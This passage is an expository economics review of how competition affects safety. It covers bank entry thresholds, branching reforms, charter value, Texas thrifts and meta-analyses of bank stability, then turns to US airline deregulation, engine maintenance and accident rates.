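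The results are harder to reconcile with the rest of Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, and with Boyd and de Nicoló's. Both models predict that in a market close to monopoly, more competition makes banks safer, because lower loan rates make borrowers more careful. This effect should be strongest in towns with one or two banks, but in those towns the threat of competition was associated with more failures. One could reasonably answer that a bank was never close to being a monopolist if anyone with $50,000 could open a rival. But then we cannot tell from the number of banks in a town which side of the U-shaped curve the town is on.

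### More risk, but also more growth

Places with cheaper entry seem to have become richer as well as riskier. In the published estimates, ten years after a census, counties containing a town just above the line, where entry cost more, produced $9 to $12 less farm output per inhabitant than counties containing a town just below it (the average was $63). They also had 11 or 12 fewer farms per thousand inhabitants (average 86) and $23 to $29 less capital invested in manufacturing per inhabitant (average $99), but the value of their manufacturing output was not clearly different.

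These effects are surprisingly large. The census figures cover whole counties, which had on average 1.7 towns with a national bank, so a change in lending by one or two banks would have had to move a county's farm output by about 15 per cent. Counties above the line already had fewer farms, but when Calef and colleagues controlled for earlier values of the same farming measures, the estimates for output and the number of farms became larger and stayed statistically significant. The estimate for manufacturing capital did not hold up under the same check.

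Carlson and colleagues conclude that competition between banks can cause both growth and financial instability. A government that had kept new banks out of these towns would have prevented some failures, but farmers would have had less credit and, if the estimates are right, their counties would have been poorer.

### How well the results hold up

Calef and colleagues consider the findings robust on the whole, but several depend on analytical choices that had reasonable alternatives. The published analysis of loan growth pulls the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end in towards the rest. When they dropped those values instead, the effect shrank to between 7 and 11 points and mostly lost its statistical significance. Adding controls for manufacturing and for growth in the value of agriculture cut the effect on entry to between 0.13 and 0.21 banks and made the estimate much less certain,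 partly because the calculation then used fewer towns.

Calef and his co-authors also redrew the graphs of entry for only the towns of 5,000 to 7,000 inhabitants. The pattern looked much the same with straight lines, but with curves the drop at 6,000 became a rise. Curves fitted to so few towns bend easily at the ends, so this reversal is weaker evidence against the study than the change in the loan figures. They reproduced the failure estimates without difficulty but did not try them with extra controls, so the result that matters most for safety is one of those they tested least.

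The law required founders above the line to raise twice the capital, so a bank that did enter there was likely to be bigger. Existing banks may have responded to the lower chance of a new competitor or to the prospect of a larger one, and Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. They think the lower chance of entry is the more likely cause, partly because some entrants below the line were large too.

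The study also looks at the effect of adding a second or third bank to a lightly regulated town. It gives little guidance on the effect of adding a twentieth bank to a city, or of the same competition on banks that must hold capital in proportion to their assets. Today, deposit insurance could make the effect larger, and supervision could make it smaller.

### When the states let banks expand

Most other evidence of this kind comes from a later reform. American states used to restrict where banks could open branches and whether out-of-state banks could enter. They lifted most of these limits in different years between 1978 and 1992, so researchers can compare states that had already opened their markets with states that had not.

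Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, measured competition by the dates of these reforms and risk by banks' loan losses. They found nearly the opposite of what happened in nineteenth-century towns. Loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after a state let banks open branches anywhere within it, and fell somewhat less after it admitted banks from other states. Banks passed most of the cost savings on to borrowers through lower interest rates.

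The losses appear to have fallen because better banks grew at the expense of worse ones. Suppose one bank loses 1 per cent of its loans and another loses 3 per cent. If they are the same size, the average loss is 2 per cent. If the better bank grows until it makes 80 per cent of the loans, the average falls to 1.4 per cent, although neither bank has become more careful. Competition can make a banking system safer by changing who does the lending. The nineteenth-century study, by contrast, tested whether a bank already in the town became more likely to fail, so a shift of business to better banks elsewhere could not affect the result.

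The reforms may also have increased lending. Carlson and colleagues cite Dick and Lehnert (2010) as finding that banks lent more to households after states lifted the limits. This resembles the faster loan growth in towns with cheap entry, but more lending is not in itself evidence of greater risk. The risk depends on who receives the extra loans and how much capital banks hold against them.

Competition also seems to have driven out weak banks in the 1920s and 1930s. Research on the Great Depression had found that states that allowed branches had lower rates of bank failure, yet individual banks with branches were more likely to fail. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener examined national banks from the period and suggested that branch banking increased competition and forced weak banks out of the industry. This could lower a state's failure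 rate even if the banks with branches were not especially safe themselves. In later work, they found that banks facing a large, diversified entrant either became more efficient, and so more likely to survive a severe shock, or left the market.

### Why studies of the same reforms disagree

A bank that may open branches across a state can also spread its loans across the state. Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching* cites earlier research which argued that the old limits on branching had created small, poorly diversified banks that were vulnerable to runs. If loan losses in ten counties vary independently and by the same amount, a bank with a tenth of its loans in each county has about a third as much variation in its overall loss rate as a bank with all its loans in one (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Real counties share recessions, so the actual gain is smaller, but diversification still reduces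 risk for a reason unrelated to competition.

The reforms also set off a wave of mergers. A merger can both remove a badly run bank and reduce the number of local competitors, and the threat of a takeover may make managers more careful. Studies that rely on the date of a reform cannot separate these effects. The nineteenth-century rule avoids both difficulties, because a national bank could have only one office on either side of the line.

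Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, tried to isolate the effect of competition by measuring the pressure on each bank. They assumed that banks are more likely to expand into nearby markets than distant ones. In a Cato Institute research brief, they give the example of California and Arizona opening their markets to each other, after which banks in southern California may face more pressure from Arizona banks than those in northern California do. Comparing banks within a state removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, such as a statewide boom or a change in state supervision.

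With this measure, Jiang and colleagues found that more competition materially increased bank risk. It also reduced banks' profits, pricing power and the value of their charters, and led them to offer more non-traditional and riskier services. Their study is closer to a direct test of the charter-value argument than the nineteenth-century study, because it measures the intermediate steps as well as the outcome.

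Distance does not fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of expansion, however, because a bank near the Arizona border is more exposed to competitors from Arizona but can also expand there more easily. Another research brief from the Cato Institute describes a study that combined the timing of interstate reform with predictions of where each banking company would expand. It found that geographic expansion materially reduced risk. The two results are compatible, since opening a border can make a bank riskier by bringing in competitors and safer by giving it somewhere else to lend. If the second effect is still present in Jiang et al.'s estimates, they may understate how much risk competition adds. A study that only compares the periods before and after a state's reform measures the combined effect, which could be an increase or a decrease in risk.

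The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Banks record loan losses after borrowers stop paying, but a bank fails only when its losses exceed what its capital can absorb. Measures based on share prices also respond to losses that investors fear but that haven't occurred. A reform could therefore reduce the average loan loss by moving business to better banks, while making shareholders more nervous about the banks that remain. Modern bank failures are also harder to interpret than those of the 1870s, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue affect both how much risk a bank takes and whether it is allowed to fail.

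Even the effect on lending differs between settings. Jiang, Levine and Lin found in *Competition and Bank Liquidity Creation* that competition after interstate reform reduced liquidity creation, roughly the extent to which banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. In the nineteenth-century towns, by contrast, the threat of entry made banks lend more. The modern reduction was smaller among more profitable banks and larger among small ones, so a bank's response to competition may depend on how profitable it is.

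The effect of competition on bank risk may also depend on executives' incentives. *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in Financial Markets* (Corbae and Levine, 2018) concluded that rules that lead executives to care more about a bank's long-run value reduce excessive risk-taking and weaken the effect of reforms that intensify competition. This is consistent with the charter-value argument, in which patience also limits risk-taking.

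## Bank data across firms and countries

Natural experiments cover only a few reforms and places. Most researchers have instead used banks' ordinary records to test whether banks with more market power, the ability to charge more than their costs, are safer. This lets them study thousands of banks in dozens of countries. But market power in these studies wasn't assigned by a rule, so something else may explain any link with safety.

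### Measuring the value of a charter

Keeley made the best-known comparison of this kind, using data on 85 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. A bank's accounts leave out the value of its charter, but its share price reflects it. Keeley therefore measured market power by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their book value, the figure in the accounts. Suppose a bank's accounts show assets of 100 and debts of 95, and its shares are worth 8 in total. The ratio is (95 + 8)/100 = 1.03. The extra 0.03 reflects value missing from the accounts, such as that of the charter.

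The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s, which fits the charter-value argument. Keeley also found that banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. Deposit insurance did not fully cover these deposits, so their holders had reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank.

The result for capital is partly arithmetic, because Keeley also valued capital at market prices. If the shares in the example fall from 8 to 5, the ratio falls from 1.03 to 1.00 and capital falls from 7.8 to 5 per cent of assets, even if the managers do nothing. The deposit rates do not have this problem. But if investors expected the government to rescue a bank, its shares would be worth more and its large depositors would accept less interest, even if it lent carelessly.

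Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, pointed out a similar flaw in the ratio. A bank's market value includes the value of deposit insurance to its owners, which is greatest when the bank is risky. A high ratio can therefore reflect either a valuable charter or valuable insurance. Later tests of the link between charter value and risk had mixed results. Gan cites Saunders and Wilson (1996) and Galloway and colleagues (1997) as finding that the link depended on the years studied, and Gorton and Rosen (1995) as finding that well-capitalised banks did not behave as the theory predicts.

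### Texas savings and loans in a property crash

According to Gan, no earlier study had tested both links in the charter-value argument, from competition to charter value and from charter value to risk. Gan tested both using data on Texas savings and loan associations, or thrifts, from 1984 to 1987. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a new federal tax law made property a less attractive investment. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 per cent below their 1984 level. The crash wiped out the thrifts' current profits, so their owners had little to protect except future profits.

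To test the link from competition to charter value, Gan compared thrifts' return on assets in 1984 with the number of thrifts in the same town. In urban areas, thrifts with more local rivals had lower returns. The estimate implies that returns were about 0.7 percentage points lower in towns with two thrifts than in towns with one, a large difference compared with the average return of 0.22 per cent, though the margin of error is wide. In rural areas the link was not statistically significant, but 85 per cent of rural thrifts had no local rival, so there was little variation to study.

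To study how charter value affects risk, Gan used a prediction that resembles the threshold in Suarez's model. When current profits disappear, thrifts with good prospects should become as safe as they can, while those with poor prospects should gamble. Gan measured risk by direct property investment and brokered deposits, each as a share of total assets. Direct property investment gave thrifts stakes in new developments. Brokered deposits came from savers across the country through middlemen, and thrifts attracted them by offering high rates.

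| Average share of assets | Texas thrifts, 1984 | Texas thrifts, 1987 | Other US thrifts, 1984 | Other US thrifts, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment in property | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Direct investments look small, but a thrift would often put a nominal sum into a development and then lend the project far more. As the theory predicts, the gap in direct investment between Texas thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles also widened, from 2.55 to 6.40 percentage points.

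Urban thrifts with lower predicted charter value, based partly on the number of local rivals, were more likely to increase their risk or fail. Gan scored each thrift 0 if it reduced direct investment, 1 if it increased direct investment and 2 if it failed. Multiplying the estimated effect of rivals on charter value by that of charter value on the score implies that a second thrift in a one-thrift town raised the expected score by about 0.17. The result for brokered deposits was weaker but became statistically significant when Gan added more controls. Rural thrifts, which the crash seems to have spared, showed no such pattern.

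This is good evidence for every step of the charter-value argument, though the conditions suited the argument unusually well. Texas law let thrifts invest in almost anything, depositors were insured, and a study that Gan cites reports that regulators did not examine most thrifts at all between 1983 and 1985. Closer supervision might have prevented much of the gambling, even if the charters were worth little.

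### Z-scores, Lerner indices and H-statistics

Studies of many banks usually rely on a few standard measures:

- The *Z-score* measures a bank's distance from insolvency. It is the return on assets plus the ratio of equity to assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A higher score means a safer bank.
- The *Lerner index* measures a bank's pricing power. It is the gap between price and marginal cost, divided by the price, and it is zero under perfect competition.
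- The *H-statistic* measures how closely banks' revenue follows their costs. It is the percentage by which revenue rises when the prices of all inputs rise by 1 per cent. It equals 1 under perfect competition and is lower where banks have market power.

A bank with an average return on assets of 1 per cent, equity equal to 9 per cent of assets and a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percentage points has a Z-score of (1 + 9)/0.5 = 20. Its return would have to fall 20 standard deviations below the average to use up its equity.

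These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same bank. Suppose every bank in a market charges 6 for a service that costs one efficient bank 4 to provide and the others 5.7. The efficient bank's Lerner index is 0.33, while its rivals' is 0.05. The H-statistic, which researchers estimate for a whole market, may still indicate fierce competition. Both figures are correct, since the bank has a wide margin in a competitive market. A bank may also have a high Lerner index only because it lends to risky borrowers and charges them higher rates.

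The Z-score can miss the kind of risk that the charter-value argument concerns. In the earlier illustration, the gamble added 3 to the bank's profit with probability 0.9 and otherwise bankrupted it. A bank that takes this gamble every year has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of surviving three years. Until it fails, it reports higher profits than a prudent bank, and they may be just as steady. It therefore gets a higher Z-score, and probably a higher Lerner index too.

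### Spain

The choice of measure changed the results for Spanish banks. In *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) tested for the U-shaped relationship that Martinez-Miera and Repullo predicted. When they measured competition by concentration, they found support for it in both the loan and deposit markets. When they used Lerner indices, they found less risk at banks with more market power, which fits the charter-value argument better, but only in the loan market. In an earlier draft, *How does competition impact bank risk-taking?*, they reported that concentration had no effect on risk.

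Martín-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás (2020), in *How does bank competition affect credit risk?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Spanish loans. They followed individual business loans from 1992 to 2007 and found that credit risk was lower where banks competed more. Boyd and de Nicoló's model predicts this, but because of the margin effect, safer loans don't guarantee safer banks. The disagreement shows that a result for one country settles little, even with excellent data.

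### Why the link is stronger in some countries

In *Bank competition and stability*, Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011) studied why the relationship between competition and stability varies so much between countries. They used data from 79 countries between 1994 and 2009, and compared banks only with others in the same country and year to rule out the influence of national booms and laws. On average, banks with more pricing power had higher Z-scores. In the average country, a fall of one standard deviation in the Lerner index was associated with a 20 per cent lower Z-score. When they pooled all the banks, the figure was almost 25 per cent.

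Higher profits raise both the Lerner index and the Z-score, so the two could move together even if market power had no effect on risk. When Beck and his co-authors examined the parts of the Z-score separately, they found that banks with more market power also had more capital and steadier profits, so higher profits alone did not explain the link. However, they found no significant link between market power and the share of bad loans. One of the reasons they suggest is that bad loans reduce earnings and so lower the Lerner index. But this should make banks with little market power appear to have more bad loans, so it cannot explain the missing link.

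The average bank in the sample had a Z-score of about 55, so a score 25 per cent lower would still leave it about 41 standard deviations from insolvency. The same percentage reduction matters much more for a bank that is already weak.

The link was positive in most countries, but its strength varied enormously. The average coefficient on the Lerner index was 1.64, while estimates for single countries ranged from clearly negative to almost 6. Beck and colleagues found that a loss of market power went with a larger fall in stability under these conditions:

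- *Generous deposit insurance.* The link was more than twice as strong in countries near the top of the range for insurance coverage as in those near the bottom.
- *Limits on other business, and banks with similar sources of income.* Governments can close one failing bank but may feel forced to rescue many at once, so banks have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals.
- *Good sharing of credit records.* Borrowers who know that other lenders will hear of a default already have reason to be careful. Cheaper loans then do less to make them safer, and the harm from thinner margins is more likely to dominate.

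Strict capital rules also went with a stronger link, although Beck and colleagues had expected a weaker one. One possible explanation is that costly capital lowers the value of a charter, as Hellmann and colleagues point out. When Beck and colleagues considered all the national characteristics together, limits on other business no longer had a clear separate effect, partly because they overlap with how similar banks' incomes are.

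They also calculated what would happen in a country that responded to a crisis with more generous insurance and tighter limits on what banks may do. The same loss of market power would then be associated with a Z-score 38 per cent lower, instead of 20 per cent lower. They used differences between countries to predict a change within one country, and they are careful not to claim that their estimates show cause and effect.

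A later study of 117 banks in 16 countries from 2011 to 2018 also found that banks with more market power were safer. In *Competition and Financial Stability in the European Listed Banks*, López-Penabad, Iglesias-Casal and Silva Neto measured safety with both the Z-score and distance to default, and found no U-shaped relationship.

### Averaging 598 estimates

With so many conflicting results, it is easy to find a study that supports either side. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, instead collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and analysed them together, a method called meta-analysis. The studies used different units, so they converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which shows how closely competition and stability move together when other measured factors stay the same. The formula is

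*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*),

where *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error and *df* is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations. They set the signs so that a positive *r* means that competition goes with more stability. By a common benchmark in economics, a partial correlation below 0.07 is less than small. An estimate with *t* = 2 and 1,000 degrees of freedom is statistically significant, yet its *r* is only 0.063.

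The average was −0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.023. The separate averages for developed and developing countries were also close to zero.

The average could mislead if researchers tended to leave unwelcome results unpublished. To test for this, Havránek and Žigraiová compared precise estimates with imprecise ones. If researchers reported everything, the imprecise estimates would vary more but have about the same average. They were more negative on average, which suggests that some researchers had discarded results favourable to competition. In one version of the test, the effect without this bias was 0.044, and estimates fell below it by an average of 1.67 times their standard error. The average standard error was 0.027, so the bias lowered the average estimate by about 0.045, to −0.001. Most of the corrected estimates were still below 0.07.

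A study's design appeared to affect its results far more than this bias did. Studies that measured stability by whether a crisis or failure occurred gave results about 0.21 more favourable to competition than studies using some of the less common measures. Using the H-statistic raised the result by about 0.11, while using the Boone indicator, which measures how strongly a bank's profits depend on its efficiency, lowered it by about 0.07. Studies that had larger samples or allowed for a curved relationship also tended to give results less favourable to competition.

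### Checking the meta-analysis

Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, repeated the analysis. They re-entered the data from the original 31 studies by hand and added 762 estimates from 35 more studies. About half of the added studies came out after the original search ended.

| | Original analysis | Replication with the new studies |
|---|---|---|
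| Studies | 31 | 66 |
| Estimates | 598 | 1,360 |
| Average partial correlation | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Average with each study counted equally | −0.012 | −0.009 |
| Range after correcting for publication bias | 0.005 to 0.065 | 0.009 to 0.054 |

The average was also near zero in the 35 new studies alone. The evidence of publication bias was weaker, since only one of six comparable tests was statistically significant.

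Bandaranayake and colleagues confirmed only two of the 13 findings about study design. They found mixed evidence for four and evidence against six, and could not clearly classify the last. They confirmed that studies using the H-statistic tend to be more favourable to competition, but did not confirm the same for studies of crises and failures. Even when they used only the original 31 studies, they confirmed just six of the 13 findings, although their data matched the original entries about 95 per cent of the time. The average is therefore much more reliable than the explanations of why studies differ.

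### No effect, or effects that cancel?

Bandaranayake and colleagues conclude that competition has a negligible effect on financial stability. Havránek and Žigraiová are more cautious, saying that harmful and helpful effects may offset each other, or that existing data and methods may be unable to detect the relationship.

The spread of the estimates is hard to reconcile with a single effect of zero. If every study had measured the same effect and differed only by chance, the partial correlations would have had a standard deviation of about 0.035, given their standard errors, but it was 0.090. Either the effect varies between settings, or different methods shift the results in different directions.

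A U-shaped relationship could also produce an average effect near zero. Suppose risk is lowest in a market with five banks and rises equally as the number moves towards one or nine. A straight line fitted to such markets would be flat, although competition affects risk in nearly all of them. For studies that fitted a curve, Havránek and Žigraiová used the slope at the average level of competition. That slope would be close to zero if the average market were near the bottom of the U.

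But effects cancel out only if some are positive and others negative, and Beck and colleagues found that countries differed more in the strength of the link than in its direction. So at least part of the disagreement between studies probably comes from their methods. In the original meta-analysis, 42 per cent of the estimates measure competition by market share or concentration, which are poor guides to competitive pressure. A poor measure tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

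The timing of the studies may also hide an effect. A typical study in the meta-analysis covered about ten years, from the mid-to-late 1990s to the mid-2000s, ending before the financial crisis of 2008. The Texas thrifts began to differ after property prices collapsed, so a study that stopped in 1984 would have missed the difference. The near-zero average is good evidence against the claim that competition makes banks much riskier, or much safer, under all conditions, but it is a poor guide to what a weak and barely supervised bank will do when its profits disappear.

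## Airlines after deregulation: accidents, maintenance and money

American airlines also lost their protection from competition within a few years, and several of them went bankrupt. But the government kept inspecting them, which it had hardly done with the Texas thrifts. It had also counted their accidents since long before deregulation, so airlines are a good test of how more competition affects safety in an industry with minimum safety standards.

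### What the 1978 Act changed

A 1938 law gave the federal government control over airlines' fares, routes and safety standards, as Navasarkian (2022) explains in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*. By the 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set and enforced the safety rules. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service.

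In October 1978, the U.S. Congress passed the *Airline Deregulation Act*, which required the Civil Aeronautics Board to rely as far as possible on actual and potential competition. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, new airlines no longer had to prove that the public needed their service, only that they were fit, willing and able to provide it. An existing airline could add one route a year without the Board's review. Fare controls also ended, and the reform was fully in place by 1983.

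Congress left the safety rules in force, declared that it intended "no diminution of the high standard of safety" and ordered a review of the rules and inspection procedures by July 1979. It also required the Secretary of Transportation to report every January on accidents, violations and the number of inspectors needed.

In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (1990), Moses and Savage set out what this arrangement required. They wrote the level of safety as

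*S* = *f*(*E*, *B*, *C*),

where *E* stands for the airlines' economic incentives, *B* for government surveillance and *C* for shared infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changed *E*. With more airlines and more flights, *B* and *C* had to grow too, and Moses and Savage argue that they did not grow enough. A decline in safety could therefore come from the airlines' new incentives or from a government that hired too few inspectors and controllers. Accident statistics only show the combined effect.

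### The accident record

Flying became safer after 1978 by almost every measure. Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, counted 387 accidents and 1,955 deaths in the eleven years up to 1978, and 237 accidents and 1,139 deaths in the next eleven, although airlines flew far more in the later period. Accidents per million departures fell from 6.5 to 3.5.

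Accident rates had been falling for decades, however, so Rose tested whether they fell more slowly after the reform. She fitted a trend with a constant percentage fall each year to data from 1955 to 1990, and found no statistically significant change in either its level or its rate of decline after 1978. Accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to tell bad luck from a real increase in risk.

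Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated this test with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion. He then fitted a trend to the years from 1960 to 1978 only and extended it forward. Passenger deaths per mile stayed close to the trend until a run of major crashes in 1994–96, but accidents per departure had levelled off and were well above it.

| Average change per year, large airlines | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure |
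|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% |
| 1990s, to 1996 | +0.8% | −13.4% |

The starting year probably explains part of the difference. Rose's trend begins in 1955, so it includes some years in which the accident rate hardly fell. Those years make the trend line flatter and the later rates look more normal.

Savage doubted that deregulation had caused the levelling off. Jet aircraft and better air traffic control had produced the large safety gains of the 1960s, and no comparable invention followed. In 1996, airlines were still flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980. Critics would have to show that competition had held the technology back, and he saw little evidence that it had.

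Still, the table shows why a falling accident rate does not prove that competition was harmless. Suppose the rate starts at 5 per million departures. After a decade, it reaches 2.1 if it falls by 8.2 per cent a year, but only 4.0 if it falls by 2.1 per cent a year. Flying becomes safer in both cases, but the final accident rate is nearly twice as high in the second. Comparing the record with the earlier trend helps only if that trend would have continued without deregulation, which nobody can observe.

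The causes of the accidents are more informative, because if airlines had skimped on maintenance or training, accidents from equipment failure or pilot error should have fallen more slowly than the rest. Rose reports that Oster and Zorn (1989) classified accidents by the event that started each one. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' total accident rate fell by 54 per cent. Accidents from pilot error fell by at least as much, and those from equipment failure fell by 71 per cent. More reliable aircraft could have hidden some skimping, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a serious decline in maintenance.

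### Rare crashes and new airlines

Fatal crashes are so rare that small changes in risk are hard to detect from them. Savage's figures for 1992–96 imply that large airlines made about 8 million departures a year, with 0.34 fatal accidents per million, or 2.7 a year. If the underlying risk rose by 20 per cent, the expected number of fatal accidents over five years would go from 13.6 to 16.3, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 3.7 in either direction (the square root of 13.6). The increase would take about 37 years to reach two standard deviations, by which time the old rate would have produced an expected 100 fatal accidents.

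Counting all accidents makes the test much more sensitive. There were about 3 per million departures, so the same calculation gives roughly four years. Most economists therefore use total accidents, many of which kill nobody, and assume that whatever makes minor accidents more likely also makes fatal ones more likely.

This assumption matters a great deal for the airlines that entered the market after 1978. Barnett and Higgins (1989), whose results Rose summarises, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines but 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, nearly fourteen times as high.

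Only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and each of those had a single fatal crash. With so few crashes, the expected number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the new airlines' true risk could have been as low as a fifth of the estimate or almost three times as high. Even a fifth would be well above the established airlines' figure, though that figure is also based on few crashes. The result also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airways, which had two accidents and very few flights, counted as new in such studies because it had just begun scheduled service, but it had flown charters for years.

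Studies of all accidents were more reassuring. Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones between 1982 and 1985 and found no significant difference in accident rates or FAA inspection results. They also found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Evans (1989) used a larger sample and found that, after allowing for other differences, new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, perhaps because the FAA watched the new airlines more closely.

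A later generation of entrants looked worse:

| Measure | Period | Established jet airlines | New airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 1979–85 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | 1991–95 | 5.05 | 7.59 |
| Pilot deviations per 100,000 departures | 1991–95 | 2.46 | 1.48 |

The figures for 1991–95 are Savage's simple averages, which don't allow for differences in routes or aircraft. (An incident is a hazardous event that stops short of an accident, and a pilot deviation is a breach of flight rules.)

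If new airlines are more dangerous, inexperience may be the reason. Oster and Zorn found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents from pilot error per million departures, against 0.16 for the largest established airlines. Competition can therefore reduce safety for a while by bringing in firms that are still learning, even if none of them skimps on safety.

### Longer between overhauls

Maintenance records show what airlines did before anything went wrong. In *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (1993), Kennet used histories that Pratt & Whitney supplied for jet engines it had made. According to Rose, an earlier version covered the complete histories of 42 engines at seven airlines.

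Kennet found that engines ran for significantly more hours between major overhauls after deregulation, and deregulation remained a significant factor when he controlled for other influences on the interval. He used in-flight engine shutdowns as his measure of failure and found no increase in them as a result of deregulation.

A companion study, Kennet's *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)* (1994), treats each overhaul as the solution to an optimal stopping problem. The airline keeps deciding whether to run the engine a little longer, at the risk of a failure, or to pay for an overhaul now. A simple version of such a model is

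*V*(*h*) = min { *R* + *V*(0), *p*(*h*)*F* + *βV*(*h* + 1) },

where *h* is the time since the last overhaul and *V*(*h*) is the lowest expected cost from then on. An overhaul costs *R* and returns the engine to *h* = 0. Otherwise the engine fails in the next period with probability *p*(*h*), at a cost of *F*, and *β* discounts later costs. The airline should overhaul the engine as soon as the first amount in the brackets is lower than the second.

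Kennet found that his model fitted the engine histories after deregulation but not those before it. This suggests that regulated airlines had not been weighing the cost of overhauls against the cost of failures as the model assumes. They had less reason to do so because the government controlled fares and cheaper rivals posed little threat.

Maintenance that minimises an airline's costs is not necessarily safer. Suppose an engine overhaul costs $450,000, and expected losses from engine failures are $10,000 in the first thousand hours after an overhaul, $20,000 in the second, and so on. An airline that overhauls its engines every 6,000 hours spends an average of $110,000 per thousand hours, including $35,000 on failures. If it waits for 9,000 hours, the average falls to $100,000, but the amount spent on failures rises to $50,000. The airline saves money by accepting over 40 per cent more failures.

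The rate of shutdowns in the real data may have stayed steady because the old intervals were so short that an extra thousand hours added hardly any risk. Kennet suggests that airlines may also have improved the quality of the work by paying less attention to minor problems between scheduled visits. In either case, airlines had been spending money on overhauls that added little safety, and anyone who measured safety by the number of overhauls would have wrongly concluded that it was getting worse.

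Engines are only one part of an aircraft, though, and the sample was small. Shutdowns are also rare enough that the study might have missed a modest increase. Other inputs did seem to deteriorate. Moses and Savage cite a Flight Safety Foundation report that pilots had become less experienced on average, particularly at small airlines, because demand for them had grown so fast. The number of mechanics is harder to interpret because an estimated 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs moved from the large established airlines to smaller ones, according to *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics*.

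### Airlines short of money

An industry-wide average can hide what happens at the weakest firms. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance and training, and its owners have the same reason to gamble near bankruptcy as those of a failing bank. A reputation for safety is also worth paying for only if the airline expects to survive long enough to profit from it.

But passengers, crews and insurers all have reason to avoid a dangerous airline, and FAA rules limit how far it can cut spending on safety. In theory, it is unclear whether an airline will become less safe when it is losing money but isn't near bankruptcy.

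Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her measure of financial health was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so that the cost of a crash could not itself create the link. The model for airline *i* in year *t* was

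expected accidents = *D* × exp(*βM* + other factors),

where *D* is the number of departures and *M* is last year's margin. It assumed that accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare events. The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, whether it flew in Alaska, and anything that affected all airlines in the same year.

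The estimate of *β* was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with an accident rate about 7 per cent lower, for example 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures. The effect is small and only weakly significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Lasting differences in management, which might make some airlines both more profitable and safer, cannot explain why the same airline had more accidents after a less profitable year.

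The effect was concentrated in the 15 small airlines, defined as those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, excluding commuter airlines. For this group, most estimates imply that a margin 5 percentage points lower was associated with 11 to 15 per cent more accidents. The effect was weaker for the 14 medium-sized airlines, and there was no clear effect for the six largest. Because there were so few accidents, Rose could not rule out that all three groups responded equally.

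Incidents were nearly thirty times as common as accidents, so she also examined incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Their relationship with profit clearly differed by airline size. A profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents.

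Some incident data comes from the airlines themselves, so a careful airline that reports more of its incidents may look less safe than a careless one. If struggling airlines reported fewer of their incidents, the true link between weak finances and incidents at small airlines would be stronger than the estimate. But the results for other financial measures were inconsistent. For example, small airlines with more working capital reported more incidents, which is hard to explain.

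Rose suggests that the FAA may supervise the largest airlines more tightly, and that these airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year. If she is right, supervision and access to credit both weaken the effect of low profits on safety.

Rose's study tests the link between profits and accidents, but not the link between competition and profits, which also change for many other reasons, such as recessions and fuel prices. As Rose says, her result is not an argument for or against deregulation unless one also knows what deregulation did to profits. If it cut margins by 5 points, the main estimate implies about 5 per cent more accidents. An increase of that size would have gone unnoticed over a period in which the accident rate nearly halved.

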